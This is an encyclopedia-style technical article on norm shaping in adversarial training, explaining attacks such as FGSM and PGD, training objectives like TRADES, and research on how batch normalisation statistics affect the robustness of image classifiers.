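# Norm shaping in adversarial training: controlling normalisation statistics to make networks robust to adversarial examples

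## Adversarial training and the two sets of statistics in batch normalisation

Norm shaping means controlling the statistics a neural network uses to normalise its internal activations, to make the network harder to fool. The name comes from Zhang and Ma (2022), *Achieving Both Model Accuracy and Robustness by Adversarial Training*, where "norm" is short for normalisation and does not refer to the length of a vector. The setting is image classification, where many classifiers contain batch normalisation layers. These layers subtract a mean from each activation and divide by a standard deviation. During training, a layer computes both numbers from the current batch of images, and afterwards it uses stored averages. Images that an attacker has altered shift these numbers from their usual values, so it matters which images contribute to the statistics and which set of statistics the network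 uses to predict.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They succeeded on every image they tried, with changes that people could hardly see. In one set of photographs, the network AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random noise does much less damage. One network classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could barely read them, but it got none of the adversarial versions right, though they were altered far less. Many adversarial examples also fooled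 other networks, including some trained on different images.

The perturbation limit, $\varepsilon$, specifies how much an attacker may change an image. Croce and Hein (2020) give the usual definition of an adversarial example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. For a correctly classified image $x$, the attacker may submit any image $z$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and $z$ is adversarial if the classifier assigns it a wrong class. Researchers often measure distance as the largest change to any pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they often set the limit at 8 on the 0–255 scale of pixel values, or 8/255 when pixels run from 0 to 1.

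Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes very little compute. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. To explain why such a crude step works, they consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. If each input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$. Because $n$ can be in the thousands, the sum can change a lot even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. This also matters for normalisation, because shifting the activations shifts the statistics that a normalisation layer computes.

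Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step on a smaller scale. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
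4. Put any pixel that has left the permitted range back at the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $y$ for the correct label,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a limit of 8. Seven such steps could move a pixel 14 units, so the projection is needed to keep it within the limit. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. The conjecture was too optimistic as a guide to testing, because Croce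 and Hein later traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the loss function it usually maximises.

### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

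For each batch, the training program approximates the inner maximisation by attacking the current network with PGD, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images for the outer minimisation. Danskin's theorem justifies treating those images as fixed during the step, but only for smooth functions and exact maxima, and neither condition holds for real networks attacked with PGD. In practice, the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

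Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images after normal training, but only 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network reached 45.8%. Adversarial training also takes more computation, because every training step contains several attack steps. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a leading defence and, like much recent work, tries to reduce the computation it needs. The obvious way to do this is to replace PGD with a single FGSM step, but training is then prone to a sudden collapse, in which accuracy against PGD drops to nearly zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy against FGSM climbs.

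For norm shaping, the important difference between the three common training objectives is which images reach the normalisation layers. Mądry and colleagues implemented the min-max objective above by replacing every training image with its adversarial version, so the network never trains on clean images.

Hybrid adversarial training uses both kinds. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a weighted sum,

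$$\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{adv}}, y),$$

with the weight $\alpha$ (not the step size of PGD) at 0.5. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, carried the idea over to ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and replaced 16 images in each batch of 32 with adversarial versions. They gave each adversarial image a weight of 0.3 in the loss against 1 for a clean one. That weight has no effect on the normalisation statistics, which count every image equally. Earlier adversarial training had used small networks without batch normalisation. Once they added it, Kurakin and colleagues found it important to put clean and adversarial images into the same batch, an early hint that the make-up of the batch matters.

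The third objective is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from an identity. A classifier's error under attack equals its error on clean inputs plus its boundary error, meaning the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. TRADES gives each part its own term:

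$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\right].$$

The second term compares the predictions on the perturbed and clean images, without using the label. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of $x$, because at $x$ itself the two predictions agree and the gradient is zero. The factor $1/\lambda$ controls the trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7% and accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. A larger network with $1/\lambda = 6$ reached 84.9% and 56.6%. Since the loss uses predictions for both versions of every image, clean and adversarial inputs both pass through the normalisation layers, as in hybrid training.

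Three measures recur in this research:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly.
- Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit.
- AutoAttack measures robust accuracy with a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning: two improved versions of PGD, a boundary-seeking attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

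A robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack is still commonly used, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

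### Batch statistics and population statistics

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the layer to speed up training, and it did: their version of a leading ImageNet classifier matched the original's accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. In a convolutional network the layer works on one channel at a time, a channel being the output of one learned filter at all positions in the image. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the values of a channel over all positions and all images in the batch. The layer computes

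$$\mu_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma_B^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\mu_B)^2,$$

and outputs

$$y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+\epsilon_0}} + \beta.$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns a scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ for each channel along with its other weights; some papers call these affine parameters. The mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ are the batch statistics. Because they depend on the whole batch, the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch.

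During training that dependence is tolerable. At inference, when the network is in use, it is awkward, since the same photograph ought to get the same label whatever else is in the queue. The layer therefore keeps a second set of numbers, the population statistics, which some papers call running statistics. After each training batch it updates them by a moving average, which Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, write as

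$$\hat\mu \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\hat\mu + \tau\mu_B, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\hat\sigma^2 + \tau\sigma_B^2.$$

The deep learning library PyTorch sets $\tau$ to 0.1 by default, so the most recent 22 batches supply about 90% of the stored value. The population statistics therefore describe the late stages of training and the kind of image the network was training on at that point. The name "population" is slightly inaccurate, because the moving average replaces Ioffe and Szegedy's full procedure, which freezes the trained network, passes many training batches through it and averages the results. *Exponential Moving Average Normalization for Self-supervised and Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) describes the moving average as a practical proxy that avoids this extra stage.

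At inference the layer replaces $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B^2$ with $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$. All four numbers in the formula are then constants, so the layer just multiplies its input by one fixed number and adds another. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, a single flag switches between the two sets of statistics. In train mode the layer normalises with batch statistics and updates the stored averages, while in eval mode it normalises with the stored averages without updating them.

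This pairing is a convention. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) points out that one can use batch statistics at inference or population statistics in training, and that either choice narrows the mismatch between the two phases. Group normalisation, proposed by Wu and He in *Group Normalization* (2018), computes its mean and variance over groups of channels within a single image. Layer normalisation is the special case with one group. Both avoid the mismatch because they don't depend on the batch or need stored averages.

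### What adversarial images do to the statistics

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the values in a batch comes from adversarial images and the rest from clean ones. In a given channel, let the clean values have mean $m_c$ and variance $v_c$, and the adversarial values mean $m_a$ and variance $v_a$. The mean of the whole batch is the weighted average,

$$\mu = (1-p)\,m_c + p\,m_a.$$

The variance takes one more step. The average squared value is $v_c + m_c^2$ in the clean part and $v_a + m_a^2$ in the adversarial part. Weighting these and subtracting $\mu^2$ gives

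$$\sigma^2 = (1-p)(v_c+m_c^2) + p\,(v_a+m_a^2) - \left[(1-p)\,m_c+p\,m_a\right]^2,$$

and, after collecting the terms in $m_c$ and $m_a$,

$$\sigma^2 = (1-p)\,v_c + p\,v_a + p(1-p)(m_a-m_c)^2.$$

The last term is the variance due to the difference between the clean and adversarial means. It is zero when the batch is all clean or all adversarial and largest at $p = 1/2$.

As an example, clean values in a channel might have mean 0 and variance 1, and adversarial values mean 1 and variance 2. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, but the direction of the differences is realistic. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, kept separate running statistics for clean and adversarial images in a large ImageNet network and found larger means and variances for the adversarial images across 20 randomly chosen channels. The last column shows the normalised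 value of an activation of 1.0, before scale and shift and ignoring $\epsilon_0$.

| Adversarial fraction $p$ | Batch mean | Batch variance | Activation of 1.0 after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 1.4375 | 0.63 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the second row, for instance, the calculation is $(1 - 0.25)/\sqrt{1.4375} = 0.75/1.199 \approx 0.63$. The same activation is one standard deviation above the mean for clean images and equal to the mean for adversarial ones. Normalisation usually comes just before a step that sets negative values to zero, so such differences can determine whether an activation is passed on at all. With a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, an activation of 0.3 normalises to about 0.04 at $p = 1/4$ and is kept, but at $p = 1/2$ it normalises to about −0.15 and is set to zero.

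The rows correspond to real training methods. Normal training has $p = 0$, the half-and-half batches of Kurakin and colleagues have $p = 1/2$, and the adversarial-only training of Mądry and colleagues has $p = 1$. Zhang and Ma use a 3:1 ratio of clean to adversarial examples, so $p = 1/4$.

How the images are grouped into batches matters as well as how many there are of each kind. If a program alternates between all-clean and all-adversarial batches, in equal numbers, the stored mean still settles around 0.5. The stored variance settles around 1.5 instead of 1.75, because no single batch contains both groups and so the moving average doesn't include the difference between their means. In train mode, neither kind of image is normalised with the mixed statistics that the network will use at inference.

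### Norm shaping, broad and narrow

Broadly, norm shaping is any deliberate choice about these statistics made to improve robustness. A designer can change the mix of images in each batch, keep separate statistics for clean and adversarial inputs, as Xie and Yuille did, or predict with batch statistics instead of the usual stored ones. The extreme case is to remove the batch normalisation layers altogether, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) propose in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*. Zhang and Ma use the term more narrowly, for their own method, which they call batch norm shaping in the full title of their paper. It adds clean samples to every batch, in both training and inference, and always predicts with batch statistics.

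## Does batch normalisation make networks easier to attack?

Under ordinary training, batch normalisation makes networks easier to attack. A network with batch normalisation classifies slightly more clean images correctly than the same network without it, but loses far more accuracy under attack. If the network trains only on adversarial images, batch normalisation no longer reduces its accuracy under attack and can even increase it.

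### Comparisons under ordinary training

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained networks with and without batch normalisation and attacked both versions with 20 steps of PGD. They mostly used VGG networks, plain convolutional networks whose development had not depended on batch normalisation, so removing it changed little else. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, batch normalisation raised the clean accuracy of the eight-layer VGG8 from 92.6% to 94.5% but cut its accuracy under PGD from 27.1% to about 10%. When they limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the largest change to any pixel, batch normalisation cut accuracy under attack from 22.0% to 1.6%.

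The direction was the same on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives accuracies in percent, and its PGD columns limit the largest pixel change.

| Data and network | Clean, without | Clean, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | 92.6 | 94.5 | 27.1 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9 | 88.7 | 52.9 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.6 | 95.9 | 20.3 | 14.9 |
| ImageNet, VGG-11 (top five) | 88.6 | 89.8 | 37.1 | 26.1 |
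| ImageNet, VGG-19 (top five) | 90.9 | 91.8 | 34.2 | 24.5 |

The WideResNet "without" batch normalisation still has one such layer, just before the classifier. The ImageNet rows show top-5 accuracy, which is how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses. Top-1 accuracy under PGD fell by 2.4 to 4.2 points.

These attacks were mild. Given the pixel ranges that Galloway and colleagues set, the attack limits were roughly 4 on the 0–255 scale for SVHN, 2 for CIFAR-10 and less than 1 for ImageNet, whereas the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8. They say they did not intend the tests as a formal security evaluation. The comparison still seems to hold under a somewhat stronger attack, since doubling the number of PGD steps against a normalised 16-layer VGG network lowered its accuracy only from 28.9% to 28.5%.

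Whether batch normalisation appears to make a network easier to attack can depend on the strength of the attack. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) repeated the comparison on more networks and also found that batch normalisation lowered accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of ResNet50, a 50-layer network with skip connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output), from 92.2% to 95.6%, but cut its accuracy under a Euclidean PGD attack from 29.2% to 9.2%. Against a single FGSM step with a limit of 4/255, however, VGG16 scored 51.3% with batch normalisation and 23.3% without. FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, and in normalised networks that gradient changes direction more quickly as the image changes. This makes it a poor guide for one large step,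 but affects PGD less because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

### Lost distances and exploding gradients

Galloway and colleagues suggest that normalisation destroys information about how far apart inputs are. The layer gives every channel the same mean and variance in every batch, which removes any information those two numbers held. Each image's representation also depends on the rest of its batch, and stacking layers amplifies that dependence. To demonstrate the loss of distance information, they sent points from two concentric circles through a deep linear network with random weights. The circles had mixed by layer 14 with batch normalisation, but stayed separate at any depth without it.

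That network was untrained and used batch statistics. The stored statistics that a network normally uses at inference can't mix two groups of points in this way. Lost distances might still affect what a network learns. When Galloway and colleagues trained networks on the circles and added noise to the test points, accuracy was slightly lower with batch normalisation (94.8%) than without it (96.1%).

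They also point to exploding gradients. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is large, a small perturbation can change the loss a lot. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in infinitely wide, fully connected networks without skip connections, at initialisation. In their experiments, the gradients settled into a much narrower range after a single training step. The explosion can also be avoided at initialisation. In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez, Joudaki and colleagues (2023) constructed a batch-normalised network with linear activations whose gradients stay bounded at any depth, as long as the inputs are linearly independent.

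Galloway and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation poorly. If gradients that compound over many layers caused the vulnerability, the penalty should grow with depth. On CIFAR-10, the penalty under PGD was 15 points for 8 layers, 10 for 11 and 12 for 13. In a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a single normalised layer was enough to cut accuracy under an iterated attack from 66.7% to 22.9%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 98%.

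In the same small network, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised accuracy under attack on enlarged digits from 53.2% to 87.9% without batch normalisation, and from 8.6% to 66.2% with it. Ioffe and Szegedy had suggested reducing weight decay when adding batch normalisation, so following that advice may cause some of the vulnerability of networks in practice.

### Predictive but fragile features

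Benz and colleagues looked instead at what the networks learn. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

and robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

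A feature is non-robust if it predicts the label well on ordinary images but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small to see. Faint, fine-grained patterns are likely examples. Benz and colleagues conjectured that batch normalisation makes a network rely more on non-robust features.

To test this, they built a training set in which only non-robust features predict the label. They perturbed images until an ordinary network assigned them a randomly chosen class, then used that class as the label. The labels look random to a person. ResNet18 without batch normalisation never exceeded 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes. With batch normalisation, it began to learn after about 25 epochs.

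In a second training set, each image combined the robust features of one class with the non-robust features of the neighbouring class. The network with batch normalisation learned the robust features first, and its agreement with them peaked at around 80% within a few epochs. That figure then fell sharply, and the network eventually relied mainly on the non-robust features. The network without batch normalisation relied on the robust features throughout.

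This is more direct evidence than the demonstrations of lost distances or exploding gradients, because it comes from trained networks and varies the features themselves. It is confounded, though, because batch normalisation makes training easier in general, and non-robust features may simply be hard to learn. Benz and colleagues accept that the two effects are closely linked. They also tested whether anything that stabilises training has the same result, by measuring how similar the loss gradient is at an image and at a slightly noisy copy of it. Batch normalisation lowered this similarity throughout ordinary training. Skip connections, which also stabilise training, left it almost unchanged by the end.

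Transfer attacks gave further support. On ImageNet, adversarial images made with an unnormalised ResNet50 fooled six networks 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 74.2% for images made with the normalised version. Benz and colleagues had expected this because robust features transfer better between networks. The result complicates a check by Galloway and colleagues, who attacked ImageNet networks with images made on other networks. Normalised targets did worse than unnormalised ones, and Galloway and colleagues took this as evidence that misleading gradients had not distorted their PGD results. But the images used against the normalised targets came from unnormalised networks, and such images are more effective anyway.

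The features account also covers other kinds of normalisation. Benz and colleagues replaced batch normalisation in the CIFAR-10 ResNet50 with layer, group and instance normalisation, which normalises each channel of each image separately. Accuracy under attack was 29.2% with no normalisation and between 6.4% and 10.8% with any of the four kinds. The penalty was smaller on SVHN, where VGG16 fell from 62.2% to 59.6% with layer normalisation and to 52.9% with batch normalisation. Awais and colleagues improved robustness by replacing one of batch normalisation's two sets of statistics, batch and population, with the other at inference. But the other three kinds don't have these two sets, so a mismatch between them can't be the whole cause of the vulnerability. Controlling the statistics could therefore remove at most part of the penalty in normally trained networks.

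### The Lipschitz constant and rank separation

A more recent explanation returns to depth. The Lipschitz constant of a network $F$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(F) = \sup_{X \ne Y} \frac{\|F(X)-F(Y)\|}{\|X-Y\|}.$$

If the constant is small, a small perturbation can only change the output slightly. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that it can grow exponentially with depth in batch-normalised networks. They represent a batch of $k$ inputs with $k$ features each as a square matrix, with one row per input and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies this matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, and then rescales every column to length 1. There is no other activation function. For every depth $m$, one can choose the orthogonal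 matrices so that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(F) \ge C e^{\gamma m},$$

where $C$ and $\gamma$ are positive and do not depend on $m$. The main proof leaves out mean subtraction, but extensions cover it and the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero.

The mechanism depends on rank, the number of independent columns in the matrix. Suppose a batch has two features whose columns, $a$ and $b$, both have length 1 and differ in direction by only 0.01 radians. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The difference column has length of about 0.007, so normalising it to length 1 multiplies it by about 141. The two columns are now perpendicular and equally long, so a tiny variation in the input has become as large as the rest of the signal. A neighbouring batch might have columns that are exactly parallel and differ slightly in length.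 Rotation and rescaling can't make parallel columns independent, so they stay parallel at every depth, and the two batches end far apart even though they started almost identical.

One layer is enough in this example. The factor of 141 would grow without limit as the angle shrank, but real layers prevent this by adding the constant $\epsilon_0$ to the variance. The proof uses many layers and chooses pairs of inputs that are exponentially closer together as depth increases. Soleymani and colleagues also place a linear classifier halfway between the two outputs, so an exponentially small perturbation of the input changes the predicted class.

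The theorem describes the worst case for specially chosen weights, and trained networks may be far from it. When Soleymani and colleagues computed the stretching factor numerically, it grew exponentially for their constructed pairs but stayed nearly flat for random pairs of nearby inputs, even at the 95th percentile. The theorem also assumes that the network normalises each batch with that batch's own statistics. Stored statistics would rescale both batches in the example identically, so this mechanism would not separate them. The theorem is therefore most relevant to methods that predict with batch statistics, including Zhang and Ma's.

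Soleymani and colleagues tested the idea by treating each image as a matrix of pixels and comparing how several kinds of random noise with equal energy affected trained networks. Photographs and digits are close to low rank, because a few patterns of rows and columns account for most of the picture. Independent noise on every pixel did much more damage to a ResNet56 trained on CIFAR-10 than noise that only changed the strength of patterns already in the image. On MNIST, small networks with batch normalisation stayed accurate under very light noise and then failed abruptly, while matched networks without it lost accuracy more gradually.

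The experiments are only loosely linked to the theorem, because they concern the rank of single images and the theorem concerns the rank of a whole batch. Noise that shifted entire rows or columns of pixels often did about as much harm as pixel noise, even though it hardly raised the measured rank of the images and sometimes lowered it. That is hard to explain by rank. The experiments also used random noise, not adversarial attacks. For ordinary image classifiers, the explanation from the feature experiments remains better supported.

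### Batch normalisation under adversarial training

All of these comparisons used networks trained on ordinary images. Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, studied the effect of batch normalisation when the training images are adversarial. They trained two versions of a convolutional network with 17 million parameters on PGD examples alone, one with batch normalisation after every hidden layer and one without. They used AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three perturbation limits. Each network was trained at a limit 10% higher than the one used for testing.

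| Test limit | Clean, without | Clean, with | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 65.1 | 75.5 | 34.5 | 39.4 |
| 10/255 | 55.8 | 69.1 | 28.5 | 33.6 |
| 16/255 | 38.9 | 54.2 | 16.9 | 22.5 |

Batch normalisation improved both accuracies at every limit, and the improvement grew as the task got harder. On MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, the network without batch normalisation failed to train at a training limit of 0.4. The network with batch normalisation reached 94.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at a test limit of 0.3.

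Sridhar and colleagues attribute the gain to more stable training. In their measurements, batch normalisation greatly reduced the size of the gradients with respect to the weights and the maximum curvature of the loss. It also made the mean and variance of the deepest feature map fluctuate less from batch to batch. Smaller networks, which are more prone to collapse in adversarial training, gained the most. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD rose from 92.9% to 97.0% for the smallest network and from 97.3% to 97.8% for the largest.

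Batch normalisation also helped certified training, which aims to guarantee that no permitted perturbation can change the network's answer. Interval bound propagation provides such a guarantee with little computation. It tracks a lower and an upper bound for every activation, so that the final bounds cover every permitted image. With this method, batch normalisation raised the share of CIFAR-10 test images with a guaranteed correct answer at a perturbation limit of 8/255 from 25.3% to 27.1%. CROWN-IBP, a more elaborate method with tighter bounds, reached 26.5% without batch normalisation and took 5.4 hours to train instead of 1.2. But at the smaller limit of 2.2/255 in training and 2/255 in testing, CROWN-IBP was still slightly ahead, with 47.1% against 46.2%.

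### Why both results can hold

In ordinary training, a network can lower its loss by using any feature that predicts the label. Batch normalisation makes non-robust features easier to learn, so clean accuracy rises and robustness falls. In adversarial training, PGD perturbs the inputs at every step so that those features mislead the network, and relying on them raises the loss. The easier optimisation then mostly helps the network learn features that still predict the label under attack. Non-robust features can still help in building a robust network, though. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, took features from ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and obtained moderate robustness by adversarially fine-tuning only the batch normalisation layers.

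The two groups disagree slightly about purely adversarial training, where Benz and colleagues found that batch normalisation made no difference to robust accuracy and Sridhar and colleagues found a clear gain. This may be because Sridhar and colleagues set a harder task. Benz and colleagues list adversarial training settings with a Euclidean limit of 0.5, which would move each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by only about 2 on the 0–255 scale if spread evenly. Sridhar and colleagues used limits of 8.8 and above, where training is less stable and batch normalisation can help more.

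The gain depends on keeping clean images out of training. Sridhar and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 with each of the three common objectives:

| Training objective | Clean, without | Clean, with | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images only | 55.8 | 66.4 | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| TRADES | 67.3 | 70.4 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| Hybrid | 81.1 | 51.3 | 16.5 | 12.5 |

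Batch normalisation had almost no effect on robustness with TRADES, but with hybrid training it lowered clean accuracy by 30 points and robust accuracy by 4. Easier access to fragile features can't explain these drops, because it should have raised clean accuracy. Sridhar and colleagues instead attribute them to using a single set of statistics for both clean and adversarial images, the same explanation Xie and Yuille had given for ImageNet.

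Like TRADES and hybrid training, interval bound propagation combines clean and perturbed data, in this case clean images and worst-case bounds, yet batch normalisation helps it. Sridhar and colleagues' implementation normalises both the clean activations and the bounds with the mean and variance of the clean batch, and only these clean statistics enter the stored averages. The network so learns to handle perturbed inputs under the same kind of statistics it uses at inference. They therefore proposed using the statistics of one batch, either clean or adversarial, to normalise both in TRADES and hybrid training, but left the experiment to future work.

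## How training and inference statistics drift apart

At the end of ordinary training, a network's batch statistics and population statistics are nearly equal, so it hardly matters that batch normalisation uses the former in training and the latter at inference. Adversarial images can make them differ at either stage. If these images appear only at inference, they shift the activations away from population averages computed on clean images. If the network also trains on them, the averages describe adversarial images, but the batch and population variances still differ on some channels.

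### Agreement after ordinary training

Some of the difference between the two sets of statistics is chance, because each batch is a small sample. The rest arises because the moving average includes values from earlier batches, computed when the network's weights were different. As training slows down, the weights settle and the average catches up.

Wu and Johnson, in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, measured the lag in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with very large batches of 8,192 images. After 30 of 100 epochs, the network's error was 52.8% with the stored averages. When they froze the weights and recomputed the statistics from many batches, the error fell to 39.4%. By the end of training, the two figures were 24.0% and 23.7%.

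A small remaining difference between training and inference statistics can help. Wu and Johnson varied the number of images that a layer normalises together and found the lowest validation error at 32 to 128. At larger sizes, the network did slightly better with population statistics than with the batch statistics it had trained on. They suggest that a little inconsistency discourages overfitting.

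### A gap in the variance after adversarial training

Xie and Yuille checked whether batch statistics and the stored averages used at inference also agree after adversarial training. They took a 152-layer ResNet trained only on adversarial ImageNet images, picked 20 channels at random from one block, and compared the stored averages with the statistics of two random batches. The means were almost the same, but the variances of some channels were not.

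They do not explain why only the variance differs, but sampling error is one candidate. Suppose a batch supplies $N$ independent values with variance $\sigma^2$ and kurtosis $\kappa$, a measure of how often extreme values occur (3 for a normal distribution). The typical errors of the batch mean and the batch variance are then about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{\kappa-1}{N}}.$$

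Extreme values therefore make the variance much less reliable but do not affect the error of the mean. If $\kappa$ rises from 3 to 50 and $\sigma^2$ stays the same, the error of the variance grows about fivefold. Xie and Yuille note that adversarial images tend to produce outliers in a network's activations. Lag may also be worse in adversarial training, because the attack targets the current weights, so the training images change whenever the network does. Two batches are too few to distinguish random scatter from a lasting offset.

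Their remedy was to train with the stored statistics, held fixed, for the last 10 of 110 epochs. This raised accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack from 39.2% to 42.2% and needed no extra computation. Two networks with dual batch normalisation (separate layers for clean and adversarial images) gained 1.6 and 2.8 points. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale and aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. Accuracy would therefore be lower under an attack that accepted any error, but the comparison is fair because every network was tested with the same attack.

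The switch has to come late because, as Wu and Johnson note, a network that normalises with its moving averages from the start fails to train. They also tried the late switch in ordinary training, for the last 20 of 100 epochs. It helped a lot when each layer normalised only two images at a time, where batch and population statistics differ widely. With large batches, it did worse than leaving batch normalisation alone. The switch therefore does not improve accuracy in general, which makes it more likely that Xie and Yuille's 3-point gain came from removing a real mismatch.

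### Swapping the statistics at inference

A network trained only on clean images has a simpler problem, because its stored averages were computed without any adversarial images. Awais and colleagues passed the CIFAR-10 validation images, perturbed with PGD, through a trained ResNet20 and compared each channel's batch statistics with the stored ones. The two differed, and the same channels tended to be off in the same direction from batch to batch. They concluded that batch-normalised networks are vulnerable because their stored population statistics are inaccurate.

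To test this, they did not retrain the networks but had them predict with the incoming batch's statistics. Each pair in the table gives the accuracy in percent, first with population statistics and then with batch statistics.

| Data | Limit (0–255 scale) | Clean, population | Clean, batch | PGD, population | PGD, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 7.7 | 69.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 1.5 | 32.3 |
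| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 23.1 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 68.9 | 58.7 | 7.3 | 18.5 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 62.7 | 63.5 | 4.4 | 19.0 |

Accuracy under PGD attack rose on every dataset, even where clean accuracy fell. The gain varied by network, and on CIFAR-10 it was 26 points for ResNet50 but only 4 for VGG16.

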